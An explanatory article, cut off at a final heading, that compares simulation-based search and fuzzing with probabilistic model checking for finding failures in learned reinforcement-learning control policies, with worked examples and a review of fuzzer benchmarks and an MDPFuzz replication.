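# Finding failures in learned control policies: simulation-based search compared with probabilistic model checking

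## Failures of a learned policy and two ways to look for them

A learned control policy is a rule, produced by training rather than written by a programmer, that picks an action from what a system observes. It is usually a neural network. Such policies steer simulated cars, fly drones and dose insulin. *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* (Le, Shefin and colleagues, 2025) uses a diabetes task in which the simulator measures a patient's glucose every ten minutes and the policy chooses a dose based on glucose levels, gut absorption and meals. The goal is to keep glucose between 65 and 105 mg/dL.

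Most of these policies come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and adjusts the network to collect more reward. A policy can earn a high average reward and still, on rare occasions, fail disastrously. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) argue that trying a policy out cannot by itself rule out such failures, so engineers want to examine it more systematically before deploying it.

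Researchers look for failures in a learned policy in two broad ways. In simulation-based search, they run the policy in a simulator and search for runs that end in failure. In probabilistic model checking, they build a mathematical model of the policy in its environment and compute the probability of failure. Both ideas are older than their use on neural networks. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) covers 18 papers on testing and verifying neural-network policies, more than half of which date from 2022 or the first months of 2023.

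### Policies, environments and runs

The standard model of a system that acts step by step is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states with one starting state, a set of actions and, for every state and action, the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the system got there. Most definitions also include a reward for training and labels, such as "crashed", for checking.

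An MDP alone doesn't determine a failure probability, because it doesn't specify which action is taken in each state. Once a policy fixes those actions, only states and transition probabilities remain. They form the induced Markov chain, which a model checker examines.

Some policies are stochastic: in a given state they pick each action with a certain probability. The chain then averages over the actions. If π(a|s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and Tr(s, a, s′) is the probability that this action leads to s′, the chain moves from s to s′ with probability

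P(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a|s) · Tr(s, a, s′).

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) gives a small example on a grid of four positions. In position A, the policy picks "up" with probability 0.3, and "up" leads to B with probability 0.2, so the chain moves from A to B with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

For some policies, it is a bad mistake to skip the averaging and assume that the policy always takes its most probable action, which is how Mazouni and colleagues describe agents of this kind. Gross and Spieker trained a policy on a simplified version of Crazy Climber, a game in which the player climbs a wall and dodges falling objects. The probability of an eventual collision was 0.0 when they considered only the most probable action in each state, and 1.0 when they considered every action the policy might pick. Anyone who checks a policy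 therefore has to know whether, in use, it will always take its most probable action or sometimes pick others.

A run is one sequence of states from the start onward. A run is a failure if, within a stated number of steps, k, it reaches a state defined as unsafe. The oracle is the rule that decides whether a run counts as a failure. It can be a simple collision detector or combine several measurements. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) give the example of two aircraft that must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment.

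Failure is thus a property of whole runs. Much of the work on verifying neural networks checks only whether any input in some small region can make the network choose a forbidden action, such as "drive forward" when an obstacle is straight ahead. Marzari and colleagues warn that a policy can be robust in this sense at every step and still end up in an unsafe state, because small errors compound over a long run.

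### Writing a requirement down

Model checkers need the requirement in a formal language. The usual one for Markov chains is probabilistic computation tree logic, PCTL, which puts a limit on the probability that something happens along a run. Take this formula:

P≤0.01 [ F≤100 unsafe ]

The letter P with its limit means "the probability is at most 0.01". F stands for "finally", meaning at some point, and the number attached to it sets the deadline. The whole formula means "the probability of reaching an unsafe state within 100 steps is at most 0.01". Le and colleagues describe the same requirement in almost these words.

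A second operator, U for "until", requires one condition to hold until another is met. The formula P≥0.95 [ ¬unsafe U≤100 goal ] means that, with probability at least 0.95, the system reaches its goal within 100 steps without entering an unsafe state on the way. A robot that never leaves the depot fails this requirement because it never reaches the goal, although it satisfies the formula about unsafe states.

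### A delivery robot

In a small example, a delivery robot meets a clear path with probability 0.9 or an icy one with probability 0.1. Its policy is to drive on in both cases. It crashes with probability 0.001 on the clear path and 0.05 on ice. If it does not crash, it delivers.

As an MDP, this example has five states: start, clear, icy, delivered and crashed. The MDP might also include a second action for the robot on the path, such as turning back, with its own transition probabilities. The policy never turns back, so the induced Markov chain does not include those probabilities. The chain has exactly four possible runs, each two steps long, and the probability of a run is the product of its transition probabilities.

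| Run | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| start, clear, delivered | 0.9 × 0.999 | 0.8991 |
| start, clear, crashed | 0.9 × 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| start, icy, delivered | 0.1 × 0.95 | 0.0950 |
| start, icy, crashed | 0.1 × 0.05 | 0.0050 |

Two of the runs are failures, and adding their probabilities gives the crash probability, 0.0009 + 0.0050 = 0.0059, or about one delivery in 169. Even in this example, the crash probability depends on the deadline k. It is 0 within one step, because the robot has only just reached the path, and 0.0059 within two steps.

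With the same policy and weather, the robot meets the requirement P≤0.01 [ F≤2 crashed ], which allows a crash probability of at most 0.01, but would violate it if the operator lowered the limit to 0.005.

### Whether a failing run exists, and how probable failure is

Corso and colleagues treat whether a robot can crash and how often it will crash as separate tasks. In their set-up, the policy and the environment stay fixed, and a sequence of disturbances, x, contains everything left to chance. For the robot, x would include whether there is ice and whether the wheels lose their grip. Each x determines the run. Falsification is the search for any x whose run breaks the requirement. Estimating the failure probability means estimating the total probability of all such x. Between these two, Corso and colleagues place a third task, finding the failing x that is most likely to occur.

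For the robot, the three tasks have different answers. Either crash is a valid answer for falsification, even the very unlikely one on a clear path. The most likely failure is the crash on ice, which has probability 0.005. The failure probability is 0.0059, which cannot be determined from a single run.

Search is suited to finding out whether a failure exists. A tester picks a test input, which is the starting state and environment settings for one simulated run, executes the run and lets the oracle judge it. Fuzzing is a type of falsification in which a program repeatedly mutates test inputs and keeps the promising ones for further mutation. If the program can set the road to icy but cannot control the wheels, it will need about twenty icy runs on average to produce a crash, compared with 169 runs if the weather is left to chance. However, the share of failures among the runs of a guided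 search is not the robot's failure rate, because it depends on which inputs the search favours. A program that has learned to favour ice will record around five crashes in every hundred runs, which could make a robot that meets the 0.01 limit appear to far exceed it.

What one crash proves depends on the requirement. If the operator had required that the robot never crash, a single crash in the simulator would show that the requirement was violated, however unlikely the run was. But one crash shows only that the probability of crashing is above zero. It therefore does not refute the claim that this probability is at most 0.01, which is true here, or the claim that it is at most 0.005, which is false.

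In *Counterexample Generation in Probabilistic Model Checking*, Han, Katoen and Damman (2009) define a counterexample for Markov chains. A counterexample to the limit "at most p" is a set of failing runs whose probabilities add up to more than p. They call each run in the set an evidence and the most probable one the strongest evidence; its probability alone is often well below p. For the robot, the strongest evidence against the limit of 0.005 is the crash on ice, whose probability is exactly 0.005 and so does not exceed the limit. Adding the crash on the clear path brings the sum to 0.0059, which does. The limit of 0.01 has no counterexample, because the probabilities of all the failing runs do not add up to more than 0.01.

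A counterexample made of two runs is easy to read, but in realistic models the set of runs can be enormous. Han and colleagues found that, for a protocol by which computers in a ring elect a leader, the size of a counterexample may grow doubly exponentially with parameters such as the number of computers. So even when model checking correctly shows that a policy is too dangerous, the counterexample may be too large for anyone to understand, whereas an engineer can replay and debug a single failing run from a simulator.

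Finding no crash proves even less. With the weather left to chance, the probability that a hundred deliveries all pass without a crash is 0.9941¹⁰⁰, or about 0.55. The operator would therefore see a perfect record more often than not, even though the robot can crash and breaks the stricter limit. That record does not establish "never crashes" or even "at most 0.01", although the second claim is true. Random runs can support a claim about probability with a stated confidence if there are enough of them. Guided search also cannot prove that a policy is safe by finding no crash. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, state that falsification offers no guarantee of correctness when it finds no counterexample. Trying every possible disturbance would provide that guarantee, but Corso and colleagues note that this can take a prohibitive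 or even infinite number of runs.

Answering either question gives some information about the other. A tester who knows the probability of each failing run can add up the distinct ones found so far to get a lower bound on the failure probability. If the tester has found only the crash on ice, that bound is 0.005. A safety requirement calls for an upper bound, though, which must account for all the runs not yet seen. If a model checker computes a failure probability above zero, a failing run exists in the model, and a result of exactly zero on a finite model rules one out.

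### What each method needs

Probabilistic model checking settles both questions rigorously for the model it checks, but that model must be small enough to check, and making it smaller may also make it less faithful to the real system. Simulation-based search is effective at exposing failures, but it gives no formal guarantee and can use a great deal of compute. Le and colleagues cite this trade-off as their reason for combining the two approaches.

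Search needs only a simulator. It can treat the policy as a black box, so the tester feeds in inputs and watches what comes out without having to know what happens inside. Corso and colleagues think this is often the only feasible option for large, complex systems. The computing time depends on how long each run takes and how rare failures are. If a crash takes 169 runs on average, a laptop can find one quickly. But at a crash probability of one in a million, unguided search would need a million runs on average, and failures are rarest in mature safety-critical systems.

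Model checking is hard to apply to large models because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables, an effect known as state explosion. Adding twenty yes-or-no facts to the robot's model, such as whether the battery is low or a pedestrian is near, multiplies the number of possible states by 2²⁰, or just over a million. That may be manageable, because Han and colleagues wrote in 2009 that dedicated tools could check models with millions of states rather fast. Adding forty such facts multiplies the number by about a trillion, which makes checking infeasible unless the model has some regularity that the tool can exploit. Speeds and distances are harder still because they vary continuously and so have no finite list of values.

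The usual remedy is an abstraction, a smaller model in which each state stands for many states of the original. Some abstractions give bounds on the failure probability that provably hold for the original model, but others leave parts of it out. Manganaris and colleagues call it a burdensome assumption that a discrete abstraction can faithfully model the environment.

Fidelity is how closely a model or simulator reproduces the behaviour of the system it stands for. It can change the verdict even when the model is tiny and the arithmetic is correct. If the robot's true crash probability on ice is 0.10 instead of 0.05, its overall crash probability is 0.0009 + 0.0100 = 0.0109, and it fails the requirement it seemed to meet. The arithmetic behind the earlier figure of 0.0059 was correct, but the model understated the risk on ice. Search depends on fidelity too. With a simulator that had no ice,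 the tester would be looking for the one-in-a-thousand crash on a clear path and would never find the more dangerous crash on ice.

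## How fuzzers and search algorithms find failures

A simulator can produce far more situations than anyone has time to run. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compares fuzzers on CARLA, a driving simulator, where each test input consists of 66 numbers that set the route, the weather, the state of the policy's own car and the positions of the other vehicles. If each number could take only two values, there would still be about 7 × 10¹⁹ inputs, and most of the fuzzers ran only around two thousand in twelve hours. A search program therefore has to choose inputs that seem likely to cause failures, and the methods differ mainly in how they guess which inputs those are.

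### The fuzzing loop

Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021), in *MDPFuzz*, present what they describe as the first fuzzer that tests policies of this kind as black boxes. It sees only the states the policy passes through and the total reward of each run. The program first spends two hours collecting a pool of random test inputs. For the next twelve hours it repeats five steps:

1. Choose an input from the pool.
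2. Mutate it by making a small random change.
3. Run the policy from the changed input for a fixed number of steps.
4. Apply the oracle. If the run failed, add the input to the list of failures.
5. If the run did not fail, keep the changed input in the pool if it looks promising, and otherwise discard it.

The last step distinguishes this from random testing. An input on which the policy performs slightly worse than it did on the parent input becomes the starting point for further changes, so after twenty rounds the program can reach a situation that a single random draw would almost never produce.

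The changed input must still describe a possible situation. In CARLA, Pang and colleagues alter the positions and angles of all 100 vehicles, and the simulator rejects abnormal arrangements. For a two-legged robot that walks over obstacles, they alter the order of the terrain but always leave flat ground between two hurdles, so that a robot acting optimally could get through. Failures can start from ordinary scenes. In one, the car was standing still and touching nothing, but the policy then accelerated without steering, and the car hit a fence five seconds later.

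MDPFuzz changes only the start of a run. If it moved a vehicle between camera frames, the scene would no longer be continuous, and a crash that followed might never happen on a real road. Other methods interfere during a run, but only through events that the simulator allows. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) describes two methods that use reinforcement learning to train a second program to disturb the simulation while the policy drives, for instance by changing the weather or a pedestrian's speed. Adaptive stress testing, best known from work on aircraft, is a similar method.

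### What makes an input promising

The oracle's verdict gives the search little guidance because almost every run passes, and a pass doesn't show how close the run came to failing. MDPFuzz therefore relies on three other measurements.

Some fuzzers use the total reward a policy earns in a run to guide their search. A driving policy typically loses reward for collisions, running red lights and speeding, and gains it for progress along the route. MDPFuzz keeps a mutated input if the policy earns less reward on it than on the input it was mutated from. Low reward is only a rough indicator of danger, because a car that waits far too long at a junction also earns little without hitting anything. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler et al., 2022) tested policies that play the video game Super Mario Bros. and found that those earning more reward usually failed less often, with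 a correlation of −0.7 between reward and failure frequency. Among the policies with little training, however, the safest one earned the least reward.

Another measurement is sensitivity, which determines how often the program chooses an input in step 1. The program shifts the input by a small random amount ΔS, runs the policy again and computes

sensitivity = |r − r_Δ| / ‖ΔS‖,

where r is the reward of the original run, r_Δ is the reward after the shift and ‖ΔS‖ is the size of the shift. Suppose that moving a vehicle by 0.5 metres lowers the reward from 80 to 60. The sensitivity is then 20 / 0.5 = 40. If the same shift lowers another input's reward only from 80 to 79, that input's sensitivity is 2. With just these two in the pool, the program would pick the first 40 times out of 42. A high value suggests that a small change can alter the policy's behaviour sharply, but measuring it costs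 an extra run for every input in the pool.

The remaining measurement is novelty: a run through unfamiliar states is worth keeping even if its reward is no lower. Comparing each new run with every earlier one would be slow, and Pang and colleagues found that it took 54 seconds with 1,000 runs in store. MDPFuzz instead summarises the earlier runs in Gaussian mixture models. Such a model is a probability density built by adding up several bell-shaped curves, ten in this case. It is high where earlier runs have often been and low elsewhere. Since the next state in a Markov chain depends only on the present one, the density of a whole run splits into small pieces:

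p(S₀, …, S_M) = p(S₀) · ∏ₜ p(Sₜ, Sₜ₊₁) / p(Sₜ), with t running from 0 to M − 1.

The program therefore needs only two mixtures, one for single states and one for pairs of successive states, and the calculation takes a quarter of a second however many runs it has processed. The program keeps any input whose run has a density below 0.01. In an illustration by Pang and colleagues, a new run has a density of 0.008, so the program keeps its input and updates the mixtures. The update raises that run's density to 0.048, so the next run like it no longer counts as novel.

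Unfamiliar states aren't necessarily dangerous, and it isn't clear how much this part of MDPFuzz contributes. Kang and colleagues report that a later replication often found more crashes, more efficiently, with simpler rules than with the mixture models. They used the updated version in their own comparison.

CureFuzz, the fuzzer presented in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025), measures the novelty of a state with two neural networks. A target network turns each state into a set of numbers, and a predictor network learns to reproduce those numbers for the states visited so far. The prediction error, which researchers call "curiosity", is small for familiar states and large for new ones. CureFuzz balances this error against the prospect of a crash when it chooses inputs, and it found fewer crashes without the error signal.

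SeqDivFuzz, described by Kang and colleagues, saves simulation time by stopping runs that don't look novel enough. During a run, it uses a Siamese network, which is trained to judge how similar two things are, to compare the states so far with a set of reference sequences. If they are too similar, SeqDivFuzz stops the run and tries another input. It can therefore miss a new kind of crash when a run begins like an earlier one but would have ended differently.

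STARLA uses a genetic algorithm to search over entire recorded runs. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) describes how it starts from a varied population of runs, some with failures and some without, which can come from the policy's training. It creates new runs by crossover, which combines parts of two parents, and by mutation, which alters a single run, then selects runs for the next generation while preserving variety. Several fitness functions, each with its own threshold, score the results, and trained models predict which runs are likely to contain a fault. Using these models instead of the simulator lets STARLA consider many candidates without executing the policy. But the policy might never choose the actions in a spliced run. Mazouni and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper that the tester still has to check each suspected failure against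 the policy itself.

A search that rewards only failures may return the same car crash hundreds of times. In the same paper, Mazouni and colleagues address this with quality-diversity search, which sorts runs by how the policy behaved. The tester chooses a few measurements of behaviour, for a car perhaps its average speed and how far it strayed from its lane, and divides their range into a grid. Each cell keeps the input whose run has earned the lowest reward so far among runs with that behaviour. At the end, the tester uses the oracle's verdicts to pick out the failures. A run in which the car speeds off the road and one in which it stops in the wrong place fall in different cells, so the grid keeps both inputs. If two different flaws lead to runs in the same cell, the grid keeps only one input, so the flaws the search reports depend on the measurements the tester chose.

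A program can also generate new inputs instead of mutating old ones. Kang and colleagues use a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into examples resembling its training data. They first train it on normal cases, then fine-tune it with a reward for runs that end in states unlike those seen before, which pushes it towards rare situations. Learning from normal cases should help keep the inputs plausible, but training and using the model takes time that a simple fuzzer would spend on more runs.

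### Finding dangerous states before testing the policy

A fuzzer finds dangerous situations by running the policy and recording where it fails or nearly fails. Tappler and colleagues first search the environment for danger without running the policy. They use a depth-first search, which follows one sequence of actions as far as it goes before trying another. When the search reaches an unsafe state, such as Mario falling into a pit, it backtracks to an earlier state and tries a different action. It stops as soon as it reaches the goal. The path to the goal, with the dead ends removed, is the reference run.

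The search's dead ends are also useful because they help identify boundary states. Tappler and colleagues define a bad state as one from which every policy reaches an unsafe state with probability 1. A boundary state is not bad itself, but at least one action can lead from it to a bad state. In their example, the reference run passes through states 0, 1, 6, 7 and 10. From state 1, the search also tried a branch through states 2 to 5 and had to turn back, and from state 7 it had to turn back from states 8 and 9. States 1 and 7 are therefore the boundary states.

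If the environment involves chance, a single attempt at an action may not reveal everything that can follow. The search repeats each action often enough to see a possible outcome of probability p with confidence c, which takes

log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

repetitions, rounded up. For p = 0.1 and c = 0.9, this gives 22 repetitions of every action in every state the search visits. For an outcome with probability 0.001, it would be 2,302. The method therefore suits environments like Super Mario Bros. better than ones where the danger comes from rare events.

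To test a policy, the program replays the reference run up to a boundary state and then lets the policy take over for 40 steps. The policy fails if it reaches an unsafe state within those steps. One set of tests starts at the boundary states, and another also starts slightly before and after them. A third set starts k steps before each boundary state and plays every possible sequence of k actions before the policy takes over. With five actions and k = 2, that makes 25 tests per boundary state.

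The tests near a boundary state start from states on the reference run because the search has already found a way from each of them to the goal. If a test started Mario in a position that was already lost, the policy would fail whatever it did, and the test would not measure how well it had learned to avoid danger. But the policy might never reach these states when it plays from the beginning, so a failed test may show a weakness in a situation that doesn't occur in use.

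The same search also provides the reference run for fuzzing. A genetic algorithm mutates the actions of this run to produce varied runs that still do well at the task. Tappler and colleagues use these runs to put the policy in many different states, then compare the policy's reward with that of the runs. The search took a few minutes on a standard laptop and the fuzzing a few hours, whereas training had taken several days on a cluster. In harder tasks the search can take a lot of computation, as Mazouni and colleagues observe, and it may find no boundary states.

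### Turning a requirement into a number

Reward was designed for training and mixes safety with speed, comfort and progress. Engineers who test control systems often derive a measure directly from the requirement instead. They write the requirement in signal temporal logic (STL), a language for statements about quantities that vary over time, such as "the distance to the obstacle always exceeds d". Each run then gets a number called its robustness, which is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if it violates it. The size of the number shows by how much.

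For the distance requirement over k steps, the robustness is the smallest margin at any moment:

ρ = min over t = 0, …, k of (distance(t) − d).

Suppose that d is 2 metres and a robot drives past an obstacle in two runs, the second from a slightly different starting position.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in run 1 (m) | 9.0 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Margin in run 1 (m) | 7.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
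| Distance in run 2 (m) | 9.0 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| Margin in run 2 (m) | 7.0 | 3.5 | 1.0 | −0.3 | 1.1 |

The first run has a robustness ρ of 0.4, so it narrowly passes. The second has a robustness of −0.3, so it fails. A pass/fail oracle would not show that the first run was close to failing. Robustness makes falsification an optimisation problem, in which the search tries to find the input that minimises ρ and stops when ρ drops below zero.

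The same idea extends to more complicated requirements. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson, 2026) gives the standard rules. "Always" takes the minimum over time, and "eventually" takes the maximum. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign.

These rules can misdirect an optimiser when a requirement combines quantities on different scales. If a car must keep both its speed and its engine revolutions below a limit, the margins might be 5 kilometres per hour and 400 revolutions per minute. Because 5 is the smaller number, only the speed affects the search, even if the engine is closer to its limit in relative terms. Repeated minima and maxima also produce sharp corners and many local low points, where methods that follow the slope downhill can get stuck.

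Most tools therefore use optimisers that only need to try inputs and compare the results. Bayesian optimisation, for instance, builds a statistical estimate of the robustness from the runs so far, then tries an input where the estimate is low or very uncertain. According to Kötz and colleagues, this method becomes less effective as the number of input settings grows.

Kötz and colleagues propose training a neural network on the recorded runs to predict how the system's state changes over time, and then converting the network into explicit formulas. An optimiser uses the formulas to calculate an input that should violate the requirement. Because the formulas may be wrong, the program then tries that input on the original system. If the system violates the requirement, the input is a real counterexample. Otherwise, the program adds the new run to the training data and repeats the process. This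 search needs far fewer runs of the original system, and an error in the learned model wastes a run but can't produce a false alarm.

*Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar distance during a run. In its tasks, an action can have several possible outcomes, such as a truck dropping a package or failing to brake. At each step, the fuzzer compares the possible next states under the policy and follows the one that appears closest to being unsafe. If several appear equally close, it searches further ahead. This guidance makes no difference in deterministic tasks, where each action has only one outcome.

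Recent work uses a large language model as the optimiser. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) illustrates the method with a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. Each input has seven throttle settings and three brake settings spread over 50 seconds. Full throttle at the first three settings and none afterwards brings the speed to 119.6 within the 20 seconds, for a robustness of 0.42. With full throttle throughout, the speed reaches 120.2 and the robustness is −0.21.

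An ordinary optimiser receives only the ten input numbers and the one number they produce. The language model also receives the requirement, the names of the inputs and outputs, and the last ten attempts with their results. A name like "throttle" is informative even before the first run, because pressing the throttle makes a car go faster. For each past attempt, the prompt gives the speed at several moments and the critical time, which is the moment that determined the robustness. The model replies with ten new settings, the simulator runs them, and the result goes into the next prompt.

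With a budget of 100 simulations per attempt, this approach needed the fewest simulations on 14 of 21 benchmark requirements and found no violation of four others. The benchmarks are public, so they may have been in the model's training data. But Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues found that adding names, outputs and critical times to shorter prompts generally improved the results, which suggests that this information explains at least part of the advantage.

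### When a failure is not the policy's fault

All these methods depend on the oracle, and a badly chosen one can make a sound policy look faulty. Earlier tests of neural networks often looked for inconsistent outputs, such as different steering when the picture barely changes. Pang and colleagues tested whether inconsistent steering leads to crashes. In 1,000 runs of 100 frames each, they forced the steering fully left or right in one random frame, and the car never crashed. When they did this in half of the frames, only 11.5% of the runs ended in a collision. An odd action is therefore weak evidence of danger, and MDPFuzz counts only events such as collisions and falls as failures.

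Studies also define a crash differently. In the CARLA tests by Kang and colleagues, a run counts as a crash if the car fails to reach its destination within 200 steps, even if it hits nothing.

Some collisions are unavoidable. If a test input puts a car one metre from a wall at full speed, no policy could prevent the crash, so retraining won't help. Jain and colleagues therefore distinguish unsafe behaviour from bugs. A policy is unsafe in a state if some possible run from there reaches an unsafe state. This is a bug only if another policy would avoid every unsafe state from that state, regardless of random events. A car that accelerates towards a wall when it could brake has a bug, unlike a car hit by a falling object it could not escape.

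By this definition, a single bad decision makes many earlier states bugs as well. If the car accelerates towards the wall now, the state in which it turned a corner 27 steps ago is also a bug, although turning was harmless. Jain and colleagues therefore also define a fault as the decision that takes the system from a state where safety can still be guaranteed to one where it may no longer be. To find it, they work backwards from the failure and search at each state for an alternative policy that is safe. Their main algorithm identified at least one fault in 86% of the failing runs, and usually exactly one. The engineer then knows which decision to correct. However, the search needs a formal model of the task that lists what each action can lead to, and many simulators don't provide one.

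The definition also ignores probability. The delivery robot from earlier crashes with probability 0.001 on a clear path and 0.05 on ice. If turning back were completely safe, driving on would be a bug in both cases, although the risk is fifty times higher on ice. If turning back carried any risk of a crash, no policy would be safe in the strict sense, so driving onto ice would no longer count as a bug. Deciding whether a policy takes more risk than necessary requires comparing failure probabilities.

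Two other techniques do not need a formal model. One is differential testing, in which the tester gives the same input to a second policy. Kang and colleagues count a crash only if an independently trained policy completes the task from the same input, which is direct evidence that the task was possible. If both policies fail, the check rejects the input, even though a better policy might have succeeded. The check therefore can't detect flaws that the two policies share, which is a concern if they learned from similar experience. Under random testing, the second policies in this comparison had failure rates of 0% on the two simpler tasks and 2.5% in CARLA, so the check should reject relatively few genuine failures. In a simulator with randomness, the check can also count a crash that it should reject, because the second policy may have succeeded by luck.

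Metamorphic testing uses a known relation between two inputs, so the tester doesn't have to know the right answer for either. In their 2023 review, Mazouni and colleagues give the example of a program that adds two numbers, which should return the same result for (a, b) as for (b, a). They also describe DeepRoad, which adds rain or snow to road images and checks that a driving network's output stays the same. That relation is questionable for a policy that controls speed, because a good driver slows down in snow.

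A more suitable relation for policies compares a task with an easier version. If a policy crosses a room with six obstacles but fails after the tester removes one, it has a bug, because the route that worked before is still open. This test needs no second policy. However, the tester has to be sure that the changed task is easier, and the test misses avoidable failures when the policy fails both versions.

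### What a search needs and what its results establish

Fuzzers and search algorithms need a simulator that the tester can reset. For quality-diversity search, Mazouni and colleagues assume that the tester can set the initial state and the random seed, the number a simulator uses to generate all its chance events. Their search and MDPFuzz also need the reward of each run. A backtracking search must be able to return to states in the middle of a run.

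With the input and the seed fixed, a failing run fails the same way again, so an engineer can also rerun it to check a repair. Without control of the seed, the same input may pass the next time. Tappler and colleagues therefore run each safety test ten times and report the share of failures. Ten runs are enough to find common failures, but the robot's 5% risk on ice would show up in only about 40% of ten-run tests.

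A reproducible failure shows that the policy can fail in the simulator and, if the oracle also checks that the failure was avoidable, that a different policy could have done better. The number of failures is harder to interpret. Kang and colleagues count two crashes as distinct if either the starting input or the path of the run differs, so thousands of "unique" crashes may come from a handful of flaws. They group similar runs to estimate how many kinds of crashes there are. Finding no failures is weak evidence even that another search would find none, because the fuzzers in their comparison rarely found crashes from the same starting inputs.

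## What search finds in practice and what it costs

Researchers who propose a fuzzer often compare it with only a few alternatives, on tasks and settings they chose themselves, and many leave out random testing. Kang and colleagues gave five fuzzers and random testing 12 hours each on the same hardware to find as many crashes as possible. They repeated each search five times and counted a crash only if a second policy completed the task from the same input.

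The experiments used three tasks. In MountainCar, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot crosses rough ground, and a run counts as a crash if the robot falls within 300 steps. The third task is driving in the CARLA simulator. A policy that rarely fails was chosen for each task, because a very weak policy would have made every fuzzer look good. On 1,000 random inputs, these policies failed 1.1%, 1.6% and 7.2% of the time.

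The table gives average results for the two harder tasks, with the standard deviation over the five repetitions. QDFuzz is the quality-diversity search.

| Method | BipedalWalker: tests | BipedalWalker: unique crashes | CARLA: tests | CARLA: unique crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 359,301 | 11,945 ± 1,087 | 1,909 | 291 ± 160 |
| Random testing | 444,764 | 8,026 ± 72 | 2,377 | 157 ± 7 |
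| QDFuzz | 131,919 | 7,330 ± 249 | 2,175 | 195 ± 133 |
| Diffusion model | 100,906 | 1,050 ± 48 | 2,380 | 188 ± 18 |
| CureFuzz | 87,379 | 1,000 ± 0 | 2,217 | 140 ± 58 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 7,413 | 97 ± 7 | 2,067 | 77 ± 52 |

MDPFuzz found the most crashes on all three tasks, but on MountainCar it found only 2% more than random testing. On BipedalWalker it found 49% more, while four of the five fuzzers found fewer than random testing. On CARLA it found almost twice as many crashes as random testing on average, but its results varied so much between repetitions that a single 12-hour search with MDPFuzz could easily find fewer. The diffusion model's lead over random testing on CARLA was smaller but varied much less.

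### Why simple methods are hard to beat

The number of crashes a search finds is the number of tests it runs multiplied by the share that crash. Guidance raises that share, but it also takes computing time, which reduces the number of tests. If guidance makes each test take three times as long, the share that crash has to triple for the search to find the same number of crashes in the same time.

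On BipedalWalker, QDFuzz nearly matched random testing, finding 9% fewer crashes in the same time. Its tests crashed about three times as often (5.56% against 1.81%), but each took 0.33 seconds instead of 0.10. MDPFuzz found more crashes than random testing in the same time, because 3.32% of its tests crashed and each took only 0.12 seconds. SeqDivFuzz spent up to four seconds on each test, presumably mostly on comparing runs rather than simulating them.

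In CARLA, by contrast, the simulation itself is slow, so it makes sense to spend some time choosing each test. Random testing took about 18 seconds per test and MDPFuzz about 23. Even the diffusion model ran as many tests as random testing did, because its extra computation took little time compared with simulating traffic.

CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz also discard inputs too readily. They ran out of inputs to mutate within four hours on MountainCar and within eight on BipedalWalker, so giving them more time would not have helped.

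At the speeds above, random testing would need about 27 hours on average to find a one-in-a-million failure on BipedalWalker, and seven months on CARLA. All three policies failed far more often than that, so we can't tell from this comparison whether guided search would find such rare failures sooner than random testing.

### Rerunning MDPFuzz

Kang and colleagues used the updated MDPFuzz because a replication had cast doubt on the mixture models, originally called coverage guidance. In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024) tested whether the models help to find failures, first with the original code and then with their own.

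The original MDPFuzz code had serious bugs. In Coop Navi, a navigation task, it stored the final states of runs in its pool instead of the starting states, so many new tests began at or near the end of a run. In BipedalWalker, about one mutation in five changed nothing. The code also lacked a proper version of MDPFuzz without the mixture models, which is needed to measure their effect.

Mazouni and Gotlieb fixed the bugs, added the missing version and reran the four original tasks three times each. Without the mixture models, the fuzzer found more failures on three of the four tasks. It was also much faster, and on those three tasks it ran the same number of tests in less than half the time. The mixture models helped only on CARLA. With the bugs left in, Mazouni and Gotlieb got the originally reported result on Coop Navi, so the bugs were probably present in the original experiments.

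For the second step, Mazouni and Gotlieb reimplemented the algorithm from its published description and added three tasks. This time they gave each method 5,000 tests instead of a fixed number of hours, so a slow method was not at a disadvantage. The version without mixture models still found at least as many failures on all seven tasks. It found 175% more on an aircraft collision-avoidance task and 33% more on CARLA, reversing the one earlier result that favoured the mixture models. They then tried 20 combinations of settings for the mixture models, and none justified using them. On every task except CARLA, the models more than doubled the total running time.

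Both versions beat random testing on six of the seven tasks, so choosing inputs by reward and sensitivity seems worthwhile. The exception was Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft has to land on a pad. Its policy failed on only about 0.5% of inputs, which made it by far the hardest task, and the fuzzers did no better than random testing. To find out why, Mazouni and Gotlieb tested four million evenly spaced inputs. The failures were concentrated in certain regions, not spread evenly as they had expected, so the fuzzers had a pattern to exploit but failed to do so. This is only one task, but the result is discouraging because engineers need guidance most when failures are rare.

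### What a crash count leaves out

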